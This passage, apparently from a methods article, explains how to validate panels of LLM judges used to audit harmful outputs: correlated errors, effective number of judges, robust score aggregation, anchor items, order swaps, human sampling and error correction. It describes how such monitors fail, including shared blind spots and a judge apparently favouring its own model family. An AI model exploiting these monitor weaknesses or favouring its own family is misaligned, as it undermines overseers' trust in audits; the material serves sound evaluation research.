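An auditor can agree almost perfectly with itself and still be biased. Norman and colleagues gave judges the same comparisons several times. Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest reliability of at least 0.95, yet it chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time, compared with the 50% expected of a judge unaffected by order. Repeating its judgements would not have removed this bias.

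*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, by Guneet Kohli of Apple, measured how often different models make the same mistakes. In the main experiment, nine judges from seven model families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. One hundred people had already labelled each pair, and their most common label served as the correct answer.

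All nine judges were right on 290 pairs, and all nine were wrong on 51. If they had made mistakes independently, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one pair. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, where 0 would mean that one judge's mistakes give no information about another's. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with about 94% in a simulation that used equally accurate but independent judges and allowed for some pairs being harder than others.

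When the judges all chose the same label, as they did on 319 pairs, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 63.1% on the other pairs. Agreement was therefore useful for deciding which verdicts to trust more, but about one unanimous verdict in eleven was wrong.

Some shared errors may be reasonable readings that fewer people chose. Of the 51 pairs that every judge got wrong, 36 were in the third of the sample on which people disagreed most. On average, 35.3% of people had chosen the panel's answer.

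However, ambiguity probably explains only a small part of the correlation. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* drew ten human labels at random for each pair and found that the ten carried as much information as 5.79 independent labels. This corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.08, far below the model judges' 0.391, even though the people had read the same ambiguous sentences.

### The effective number of auditors

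Researchers can express this overlap as an effective number of auditors, meaning how many independent auditors would carry the same information as the actual ones. Suppose k auditors score a passage. Each one's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two auditors have correlation r. Their average has k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, so

variance of the average = (kσ² + k(k − 1)rσ²) / k² = σ² × (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

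The average of n independent auditors would have variance σ²/n. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for n gives

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Nine judges with a correlation of r = 0.391 provide the equivalent of 9 / 4.128, or 2.18, independent opinions. Three judges with the same correlation provide 3 / 1.782, or about 1.7, and five provide 1.95. The fourth through ninth judges together therefore add only about half an independent opinion. Adding more judges at this correlation cannot raise the total above 1/r, which is 2.56 here.

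Correlated errors can make a panel's vote much less reliable. Suppose each auditor in the invented audit is wrong about 10% of passages. If the three err independently, the majority is wrong on 2.8% of passages, and all three are wrong on 0.1%. Suppose instead that on 39.1% of passages the auditors are either all right or all wrong, and that they err independently on the rest. Their errors then have a correlation of 0.391, the majority is wrong on 5.6% of passages, and all three are wrong on 4.0%. The panel still makes fewer mistakes than one auditor, but unanimous mistakes are about 40 times as common as they would be if the auditors erred independently.

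The correlation between judges varies between tasks. In *ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026), 13 models scored answers on several qualities. On two of the datasets, whether one judge scored close to the reference had a correlation of 0.45 to 0.53 with whether another did, so three judges were worth about 1.5 independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine judges together were worth between 1.9 and 2.5 independent ones across two more sentence tasks, a set of pairwise comparisons and several changes of prompt. Asking the judges to reason before answering lowered that number from 2.18 to 1.94.

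The formula also leaves out any error that is the same on every passage. If all three auditors score every passage one point too high, their errors can still have a correlation of 0, because correlation measures only how errors vary together. The effective number would then be 3, even though the average is one point too high. Researchers can detect such a constant error only by comparing the marks with an outside standard.

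### How far different families help

Among the nine judges, using different families reduced shared mistakes only modestly. The two judges from OpenAI had an error correlation of 0.437 and the two from Meta 0.435, while judges from different families averaged 0.389. By the formula, three auditors with a correlation of 0.437 are equivalent to 1.60 independent ones, and three with 0.389 are equivalent to 1.69. These results include only two same-family pairs. The gap between same-family and cross-family correlations was also larger on the pairwise comparisons (0.109 instead of 0.047), so the benefit of diversity may depend on the task.

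The three most similar pairs all came from different families. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.603, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout had the lowest, at 0.161. A panel of three auditors with a correlation of 0.161 between each pair would be worth 2.27 independent auditors. A company can therefore gain more by measuring which auditors err together than by counting how many developers the auditors come from.

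Choosing the best model from each family can even reduce independence, probably because good judges fail mainly on the same difficult items. When *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* kept only the most accurate judge from each of the seven families, the effective number of votes was 1.93, against an average of 2.09 for seven-judge panels drawn from the nine. The paper also cites Kim and colleagues (2025), who studied more than 350 models and found that they agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time on some tests.

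The company in the invented audit still has reason to keep family A off the panel, but it can't assume that auditors from B, C and D err independently.

The idea that varied panels make better judges dates largely from *Replacing Judges with Juries*, where Verga and colleagues (2024) proposed a "Panel of LLM Evaluators", or PoLL. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* summarises their results as showing that panels of smaller, varied models outperformed a single large judge on six datasets. The newer finding that the best single judge equals or beats the panel seems to conflict with this, but the result depends largely on which single judge the panel is compared with. The nine judges averaged 67.5% accuracy, and their majority vote reached 72.0%, a clear improvement on a typical judge but only 0.2 points above the best one, Qwen3-32B. On a second sentence task, the best judge beat the panel by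 6.5 points.

Researchers who don't already have the correct answers can't tell which auditor is best. The best auditor also changed between datasets, with Qwen3-32B first in the main experiment and Claude Sonnet 4.5 first on the second sentence task. A panel is a reasonable hedge until a company has tested its auditors, after which one good auditor may be enough.

Reese and colleagues' results for replies to people showing signs of psychosis fit this pattern. Four models answered 16 messages, and two human raters checked each of the 64 replies against seven criteria, such as whether it validated a delusion. Three models that had not written any of the replies then judged them by the same criteria. Kappa against the raters' consensus was 0.75 for Gemini, 0.68 for Qwen, 0.56 for Kimi and 0.74 for the majority vote. The panel therefore did about as well as Gemini, its best member, even though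 Kimi was much weaker. The difference of 0.01 across 448 judgements is too small to show that Gemini alone was better.

A panel can help more when it searches for faults than when it votes on them. Calboreanu planted five defects in a 114-line set of instructions and had models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI search for them in 12 runs. Together, the models found all five. That total doesn't show that the vendors' models tend to miss different defects, because it would be the same if one vendor's model had found all five alone. Researchers need to list what each auditor found, and even then, five defects are too few to measure how much the auditors' mistakes overlap.

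Accepting every fault that any auditor reports catches more faults but also raises more false alarms. If four independent auditors each miss 30% of faults and wrongly flag 5% of sound passages, together they miss only 0.8% of faults but wrongly flag 18.5% of sound passages. This rule is useful for collecting passages that someone will check, but it is a poor way to estimate a harm rate.

### Combining scores when one auditor is faulty

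The rule for combining scores determines how much a single faulty auditor can distort the result. Suppose two of the three auditors in the invented audit each miss 10% of harmful passages and wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent. The third may be just as accurate, or it may give every passage the same answer. The table shows the harm rate the panel would report under attack, where the true rate is 40%.

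| Third auditor | Majority vote | Average of the three auditors' rates |
|---|---|---|
| Works like the others | 39.3% | 39.0% |
| Always answers "harmless" | 32.6% | 26.0% |
| Always answers "harmful" | 45.5% | 59.3% |

Majority voting limits the damage but doesn't remove it. An auditor that always answers "harmless" has the same effect as removing that auditor and counting ties as harmless. If two of the three auditors are stuck on the same answer, the panel always returns that answer.

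The median offers similar protection for marks out of ten. If two auditors give a passage 8 and the software records a 0 because it cannot read the third auditor's reply, the average is 5.3 and the median is 8. Acharya and colleagues' software could not read an average of 0.59% of judges' replies on one dataset and 3.38% on another, and for the smallest judge the figure reached 33%.

When auditors score several qualities at once, taking the median of each quality separately can miss an unusual combination of scores. Acharya and colleagues propose the geometric median, which is the set of scores with the smallest total distance to the auditors' sets. Suppose a passage deserves 2.5 out of 5 for both harm and coherence. Two working auditors give it (2, 2) and (3, 3), and a faulty one gives it (0, 5).

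| Rule | Harm | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| Separate medians | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Geometric median | 2.2 | 2.8 |

The geometric median is closest to the correct scores because the faulty auditor's scores are far from those of the other two. When the auditors score only one quality, the geometric median is the same as the ordinary median.

Acharya and colleagues tested the rules for combining scores by corrupting judges' scores. In one test, they replaced 30% of the score sets from a three-judge panel with random combinations of the lowest and highest marks. On a scale from 0 to 4, the typical error was about 1.45 with the average and 1.18 with the geometric median. At that rate, at least two of the three judges are corrupted on about 22% of items. The geometric median's main assumption fails on those items, so its protection isn't guaranteed there, but it still had a lower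 typical error than the average.

Some of the researchers' larger improvements are less relevant to an audit. In another test, the average had an error of 4,951 and the geometric median had an error of about 9.2, because the corrupted scores could lie far outside the scale. A company can prevent that by rejecting any score above 10. The researchers also corrupted each judge's scores separately, so the tests don't cover auditors that fail together.

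When no auditors were corrupted, the geometric median's error was only a little larger than the average's, typically by 0.9% and at most by 6.4%. The average was slightly better when the added errors were random and unbiased, since such errors tend to cancel out. A median also discards the mark of a lone auditor that is right. If only family D's model recognises a dangerous chemical recipe, its mark of 9 has no effect when the other two give a 2. The company should therefore have someone read the passages on which one auditor differs sharply from the rest.

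No combining rule can do much about mistakes that most auditors share. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tested the Dawid-Skene method, which estimates each judge's accuracy from the pattern of votes and gives more weight to those that seem more accurate. In the main experiment it was right 70.7% of the time, slightly less often than a simple majority. The method overrates judges that repeat one another's mistakes, because it treats agreement as a sign of accuracy. Weighting the judges by their true accuracy, which requires the correct answers, raised the result only from 72.0% to 72.2%.

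## How to validate a panel before relying on its scores

Because auditors can make the same mistakes, a company needs to test its panel before relying on the scores. The table lists five checks in the order the company would use them. The first three come before the main scoring, when a faulty auditor is still easy to replace.

| Check | Failure it detects | Failure it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor items | An auditor cannot recognise a known fault | Faults that the anchor items do not include |
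| Repeated scoring | Verdicts change by chance | Mistakes that an auditor makes every time |
| Order swaps | Verdicts depend on which answer comes first | Favour that follows an answer to either position |
| Blinded human labels | The panel makes mistakes that people do not | Mistakes that people make too |
| Re-analysis without each family | The result depends on one family's auditor | Mistakes common to every family |

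### Anchor items

The company in the invented audit could make anchor items, which are passages with a known correct score, from 60 harmless replies. An expert would write a dangerous instruction into a copy of each, and the company would shuffle all 120 replies among the ordinary passages for the auditors to score. Each altered reply has the same topic and style as its original, so neither topic nor style can explain a difference in their scores.

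A small anchor set puts only a loose limit on an auditor's error rate. An auditor that scores 20 anchor items without a mistake may still be wrong on up to 14% of similar passages, at 95% confidence. With 60 items, the limit is about 5%.

The choice of faults matters as much as the number of items. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested judges that compare a clinical note with the transcript of the consultation and report errors. Notes that clinicians had written for public collections were an unreliable answer key, because all 98 that the team checked differed materially from their own transcripts, averaging 10.7 such discrepancies per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other.

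The team therefore built its own key by listing the facts in each transcript, repairing the notes to match, and then removing, adding or altering one fact at a time. Removing a fact was difficult because clinical notes are repetitive, and only 71 of 126 attempts to delete every trace of a fact passed a check by models from several families.

Eight judge designs then scored the flawed notes and their correct versions. They gave the flawed note the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an addition or alteration, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission, where chance would give 50%. No design flagged notes with omissions reliably more often than complete ones when it saw one note at a time. Rewording the prompt or taking votes mostly changed how readily the judges flagged a note. Detection improved when the judge first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked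 for each one in the note. One such prompt caught 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones.

Anchor items with only added errors would not have revealed this problem. If the company's rubric covers missing warnings, its anchor items should include replies with a necessary warning removed.

Anchor items also don't show how often an auditor will catch the same fault in real passages. When Fox and colleagues moved from their constructed notes to notes from commercial products, none of the score thresholds they had set carried over.

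Researchers also use the word "anchor" for a description of a point on a scale. *SGHA* gave its five judges a description of every score from 0 to 10. A 5 meant a plausible research idea that lacked important assumptions, scope or definitions, and an 8 meant a well-posed problem that was mostly ready for an expert to refine. Such descriptions don't test whether the judges use the scale the same way. The *SGHA* system averaged 5.99 for overall quality and a rival running on Claude Opus averaged 5.84, but there were no proposals of known quality to check either figure against.

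An anchor item could test whether those scores partly reflect formatting. *SGHA* scored 7.61 on stating what remained ambiguous, and the rival scored 3.57. But *SGHA*'s proposals had a separate field for ambiguities, while the rival's were marked as not providing one. Researchers could move the contents of that field into the main text of some *SGHA* proposals and have the judges score both versions. If the edited versions scored lower, the judges would be rewarding the heading as well as the content.

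### Repeated scoring and order swaps

In repeated scoring, each auditor scores the same passages several times in fresh sessions. Norman and colleagues recommend at least three runs with caching switched off, because a cache would return the stored verdict instead of a new one. They also recommend a temperature of 0, where a model's output is least random. But a company that plans to audit at a higher temperature should test at that temperature. Norman and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1.

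Repeated scoring can't detect a steady preference for one position, such as Qwen 3 8B's, but an order swap can. If F is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the first answer in both orders, and S the share in which it picks the second answer in both orders, then, leaving out ties,

share of wins for the first position = 0.5 + (F − S) / 2

Norman and colleagues suggest checking that this share is within 10 points of 50% before calling a highly repeatable judge reliable. That limit is generous, because a judge at 60% has an F at least 20 points larger than its S and so contradicts itself on at least a fifth of all pairs. Contradictions can also cancel out in the share. If F and S are both 20%, the judge shows no overall preference for either position but contradicts itself on 40% of pairs. Researchers should therefore also report the share of reversed verdicts.

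The test passages should be as difficult as those in the audit. Among 16 judges, the median share of reversed verdicts rose from 9% on MT-Bench to 17% on JudgeBench, a harder set of comparisons with objectively correct answers. The share for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B rose from 7.7% to 25.3%. That model had the fifth-highest kappa of 21 judges on MT-Bench and the second-lowest on JudgeBench, so a good result on one public test is weak evidence that a model will judge well elsewhere.

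When a panel scores passages one at a time instead of in pairs, researchers can still check for order effects if an auditor reads several passages in one session. They can shuffle the passages and have the auditor score them again, to see whether a passage gets a worse mark when it follows a good one.

### Testing a safety score without an answer key

Sometimes researchers have no labelled passages. Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, consider a Norwegian public agency that has to choose the safest of several models, although nobody has built a suitable safety test in Norwegian. Their tool, SimpleAudit, has one model (the "auditor", as in Petri) question the target and another judge the conversation. The judge rates each conversation from 0, the most severe failure, to 4, and the tool converts the average to a score out of 100.

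One approach to validation replaces the answer key with three requirements. The tool must respond to a known difference in safety, its scores must depend mainly on the target, and those scores must stay stable when the test is repeated. A trial of this approach used eight Norwegian scenarios and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models.

For the known difference, three sizes of the model were compared with "abliterated" copies, which had lost their tendency to refuse harmful requests. Each version went through the test ten times. The results were measured by AUROC, the probability that a random run of the normal model scores higher than a random run of the altered one, where 0.5 is chance. With the largest local model as both questioner and judge, AUROC was 1.00, 0.98 and 1.00 for the three sizes. It was at least 0.89 for every combination of the two larger questioners and judges.

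This is an anchor test for whole models, because the researchers know which version should score worse even though they don't know the correct score for any conversation. But removing a model's refusals is a drastic change, and a tool that detects it may still fail to separate two fairly safe models, as the agency needs it to do. Gautam and colleagues acknowledge that the contrast covers only safety that comes from training a model to refuse.

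To test whether scores depended mainly on the target, the team varied the target, questioner and judge and calculated, for each of the three,

partial η² = variation due to the factor / (variation due to the factor + unexplained variation)

| Factor | Partial η² | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.52 | 0.41 to 0.62 |
| Questioner | 0.28 | 0.21 to 0.39 |
| Judge | 0.25 | 0.18 to 0.34 |

The figures add up to more than 1 because each has a different denominator. The target accounts for the most variation, but the questioner and judge together account for about two thirds as much when all three are measured against the same unexplained variation. The target's figure also includes the planted difference between normal and altered models, although the team reports similar results from analysing the two groups separately.

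A judge's strictness partly cancels out when the same judge scores every target, but the questioner's influence is harder to remove. When GPT-5 asked the questions, the normal models scored so low that there was little difference between them. An audit of an attack has the same problem if the attack defeats every victim, because the results can't show which victim resists best.

A single run of a normal model typically scored 8.3 points away from the model's ten-run average, while the average of nine runs was 0.9 points away. Gautam and colleagues conclude that ten runs make the score stable to within about a point, but the nine runs came from the same ten, so the two averages were bound to be close. If runs vary independently, the average of ten new runs would typically be nearly 3 points from the long-run score, and two such averages would differ by about 4. This variation is small compared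 with most of the 5 to 20 point differences the team wants to detect, but not compared with the smallest.

A tool can meet all three requirements and still favour one family. The targets and local judges in this test were all Qwen3.5 models, so a judge that was equally generous to every Qwen model would have passed. When the team compared the local judges with GPT-5, the smallest gave a mild or passing rating to 44% of the cases that GPT-5 had rated critical or high, and the two larger judges each did so for about 10%. GPT-5 did so for 4% when compared with its own verdicts. This comparison is useful for rejecting weak judges, but it can't detect mistakes that GPT-5 and the local judges share. Gautam and colleagues name calibration against human judgement as a next step.

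The requirements are strict enough that some scores fail. When the team applied them to Petri, the score for "concerning" behaviour met all three, but some of Petri's other 37 scores did not. A company should choose its score before running the test, since picking one afterwards because it passed would make the result look stronger than it is.

### Drawing the human sample

Human labels on the audit's own passages can expose mistakes that the whole panel shares. Omissions are a good example, because Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors. The labeled sample should cover every victim, every condition, and both flagged and unflagged passages.

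*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) shows why validating a panel on one audited model in one condition is not enough. Four models received descriptions of correlations that did not justify a causal claim. Each model gave 60 replies to academic questions and 60 to requests for practical advice. Depending on the model, 91.7% to 100% of the academic replies showed appropriate caution, compared with 6.7% to 18.3% of the practical ones.

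If researchers checked a judge on 50 practical replies from one of these models, only about 3 to 9 would be cautious, too few to show whether the judge recognises caution. A sample of 50 academic replies would contain at most about 4 incautious ones. Neither sample would show how the judge handles the other three models. Okumura also asked the models to reconsider their practical advice, which usually restored the caution, so a full sample would include the revised replies as a third condition.

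Flagged passages show how often the panel raises false alarms, and unflagged ones show what it misses. Suppose the panel in the invented audit flags 36 of the 100 attacked passages. People label 25 of the flagged passages and find 23 harmful, then label 25 of the 64 unflagged ones and find 3 harmful. The estimated harm rate is

0.36 × 23/25 + 0.64 × 3/25 = 41%

The weights matter because flagged passages are overrepresented in the sample. Without the weights, the panel seems to have caught 23 of 26 harmful passages, or 88%. With them, it caught about 33 of an estimated 41, or 81%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the unflagged passages, so in this example they should get about two thirds of the labels.

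The number of labels needed grows quickly. For example, four victims, two conditions and two verdicts make 16 groups, which require 400 labels at 25 per group. Someone who neither scores nor analyses the passages should draw the sample, because this requires the key that identifies each passage's victim and condition.

### Endorsement and measurement

Reviewers can measure a panel's accuracy by scoring the passages without seeing its verdicts. A reviewer who sees a verdict and decides whether it looks right is only endorsing it, and may miss mistakes. Suppose a panel is wrong about 10% of passages, and a reviewer who sees its verdicts notices half of the mistakes. The review then shows 95% agreement and an error rate of 5%, half the true figure. Lai and Huang's 718 acceptances out of 719 were made with the verdicts visible, so they don't measure the panel's error rate.

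A study can contain both blinded and unblinded review. In Fox and colleagues' study, a physician who was also an author checked 70 items from six stages of the work, but was blinded for only three of those stages. In one blinded comparison, the physician read ten notes on which the team's new method and the best single-prompt judge had reached opposite conclusions, and sided with the new method every time. If the two methods were equally good, a result this lopsided would occur about once in 500 attempts. But the team chose these notes because the methods disagreed on them, so the result shows which method is better on such notes but doesn't measure how often either is wrong in general.

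Endorsements are quick and can reveal a misread rubric or a software fault. Only measurements can supply the error rates for a correction.

### Comparing a judge with people, family by family

*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* reports its human validation separately for each model family. Participants used a GPT or Claude model to reproduce an image, write to an employer and invent funny acronyms. GPT-5 scored their submissions from 1 to 5. Three people from a group of five lab members also scored 54 submissions for each task.

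| | Submissions made with GPT | Submissions made with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Average from GPT-5 | 3.85 | 3.56 |
| Average from people | 3.52 | 3.40 |
| Correlation between GPT-5 and people | 0.179 | 0.483 |

GPT-5 put the GPT submissions 0.29 points ahead, while people put them only 0.12 ahead. The paper gives the difference between these gaps as 0.18 points (p = 0.07), which suggests that GPT-5 favours its own family but is not statistically clear. GPT-5 also agreed less with people about the GPT submissions, but with about 27 submissions per family, a difference in correlation this large would occur by chance roughly one time in four. Neither pattern would be visible from the overall correlation of 0.301 alone.

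The paper also reran its main analysis with a term for model family, and the other results stayed the same to four decimal places. The design guarantees this because each family had equal numbers of participants in every combination of model strength and advertised strength. A constant bonus for GPT therefore can't distort the main results, but this check would not reveal a bonus given only to the strongest GPT model.

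Researchers often justify replacing people with a model by showing that the model agrees with people as well as they agree with one another. *Rating the Pitch* makes this argument with average correlations of 0.301 between GPT-5 and the raters and 0.298 between pairs of raters. But the first figure compares GPT-5 with the average of three people, which is less noisy than one person's score and therefore easier to match. If r is the correlation between two raters and all raters are equally good, another person's correlation with the average of three would be

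expected correlation = 3r / √(3 + 6r)

| Task | GPT-5 | Expected for another person |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Message to employer | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| Acronyms | 0.16 | 0.32 |

By this fairer comparison, GPT-5 did at least as well as a person on the image task, which had a target to match, but less than half as well on the other two tasks.

### Correcting a rate for known errors

Once researchers know how often the panel errs, they can correct its rates. Sensitivity is the share of harmful passages that the panel flags, and specificity is the share of harmless passages that it leaves unflagged. In the earlier algebra these are 1 − β and 1 − α. Solving that equation for the true rate gives

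true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

Suppose the panel has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, and reports harm rates of 36% under attack and 9% without it. Then

attacked: (0.36 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.31 / 0.75 = 41%

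unattacked: (0.09 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.75 = 0.04 / 0.75 = 5%

The correction raises the attack's estimated effect from 27 points to 36. It increases the higher harm rate because misses outnumber false alarms when harm is common, and lowers the other rate because false alarms outnumber misses when harm is rare.

The formula can't make a poor auditor's scores reliable. As sensitivity and specificity approach chance, the denominator approaches zero, and small errors in the observed rate become large errors in the corrected one. For Fox and colleagues' fact-listing prompt, the denominator is 0.369 + 0.938 − 1 = 0.307, so the correction would more than triple any sampling error in the observed rate. The formula can also return a negative rate if the panel flags fewer passages than its estimated false alarm rate alone would predict, either by chance or because that estimate is wrong.

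### Why each victim and condition needs its own error rates

The 36-point estimate depends on the panel having the same error rates in both conditions. Suppose odd phrasing under attack lowers specificity from 0.95 to 0.85. The corrected rate under attack is then (0.36 + 0.85 − 1) / 0.65, or 32%, and the effect is 27 points. Using 0.95 for both conditions would overstate the effect by 9 points.

A blinded classifier can still make more errors in one group than in another. *Rating the Pitch* also used Claude Haiku 4.5 to label participants' messages to their chatbot as collaborative or directive. Its agreement with human labels was only fair (kappa 0.269 on 100 messages). The paper argues that because the classifier did not know what participants had heard about their model, its errors were the same in every group and could only weaken the differences between them. But on the acronym task,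 participants who expected a weak model wrote longer messages than those who expected a strong one. If the classifier is more likely to mislabel long messages as collaborative, it will create a difference between the groups without knowing who belongs to which. The 100 messages covered all three tasks and both labels, but the team did not balance them by group.

An auditor may miss harm more often in one audited model's outputs than in another's, either because it favors models from its own family or because that model expresses harm less directly. Using a single sensitivity estimate for all audited models would leave that bias in the ranking.

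Uncertainty in the error rates also widens the interval around a corrected rate. If p is the corrected rate and V stands for the variance of each estimate, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(V(observed rate) + p² × V(sensitivity) + (1 − p)² × V(specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the 100 attacked passages, the observed 36% has a margin of error of about ±9 points. Dividing by 0.75 widens the margin to ±13, even if the company knows the error rates exactly. If the company estimated those rates from a separate set of 50 harmful and 50 harmless attacked passages, the margin is ±15. With only 10 of each, it is ±21.

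The effect of the attack is even less certain, because it combines two corrected rates. With 50 harmful and 50 harmless labelled passages for each condition, correction changes the estimate from 27 ± 11 points to 36 ± 18. Having the panel score 10,000 passages in each condition would reduce the corrected margin only to about ±11, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the human labels. Pooling the labels from both conditions would narrow the interval further, but would bring back the bias if the error rates differ between conditions.

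The formula is most useful when the labels come from a separate set of similar passages. When people have labelled a sample of the audit's own passages, the weighted estimate is simpler and doesn't assume that error rates from other passages apply. People could reasonably label every passage in an audit of only 200.

### Removing one family at a time

The last check is to recalculate the main result leaving out one family's auditor at a time, averaging the remaining auditors' rates to avoid ties. Suppose the auditors from B, C and D measure the attack's effect as 22, 24 and 44 points. The average is 30. It falls to 23 without D, but rises to 34 without B and 33 without C, so the measured effect depends heavily on D's auditor.

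People can then label the passages on which D disagrees with both B and C, to see which of them is right.

### What to disclose

Gautam and colleagues list what a safety comparison should disclose, including the test itself, the exact models in each role, the evidence of stability and the claims that the results do not support. For a blinded panel, another team would need the following:

- **Passages:** the victims' exact versions, the requests, the attack or change in training, the sampling settings, and any passages the researchers excluded.
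- **Auditors:** their exact versions, settings, roles and dates of use, and any relation to the victims by developer, base model or training data.
- **Instructions and blinding:** the full rubric and prompts, what the researchers removed from the passages, and how well auditors could guess the victim and condition.
- **Scoring:** the number of runs, the rules for combining scores and settling ties, the treatment of unreadable replies, and when the researchers fixed these rules.
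- **Validation:** anchor results for each kind of fault, the share of verdicts that changed on repeats and swaps, and the counts of correct and mistaken verdicts in the human sample for each victim and condition. Readers also need to know how the researchers drew the sample and whether the raters saw the panel's verdicts.
- **Results:** observed and corrected rates with their intervals, and the main result without each family.

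Individual scores are more useful than averages because other researchers can combine them differently. Norman and colleagues plan to release every verdict in their study, along with the judge's reasoning and raw reply. They also warn that companies sometimes update hosted models without announcing it, so a second team may get different scores from an auditor with the same name. Rescoring the original anchor items and comparing the results with the saved scores would show whether the auditor has changed.

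A ranking alone also leaves out information that could change a decision. Gautam and colleagues compared two 27-billion-parameter models, Borealis and Google's Gemma 3, on 36 Norwegian scenarios. Borealis scored 6.0 points higher overall and had a lower rate of critical failures (15.3% versus 22.8%). On the scenarios about language, however, its critical failure rate was 3.8 points higher than Gemma's. Borealis's overall score was also only 43.7 out of 100, so even the higher-ranked model did poorly on this test.
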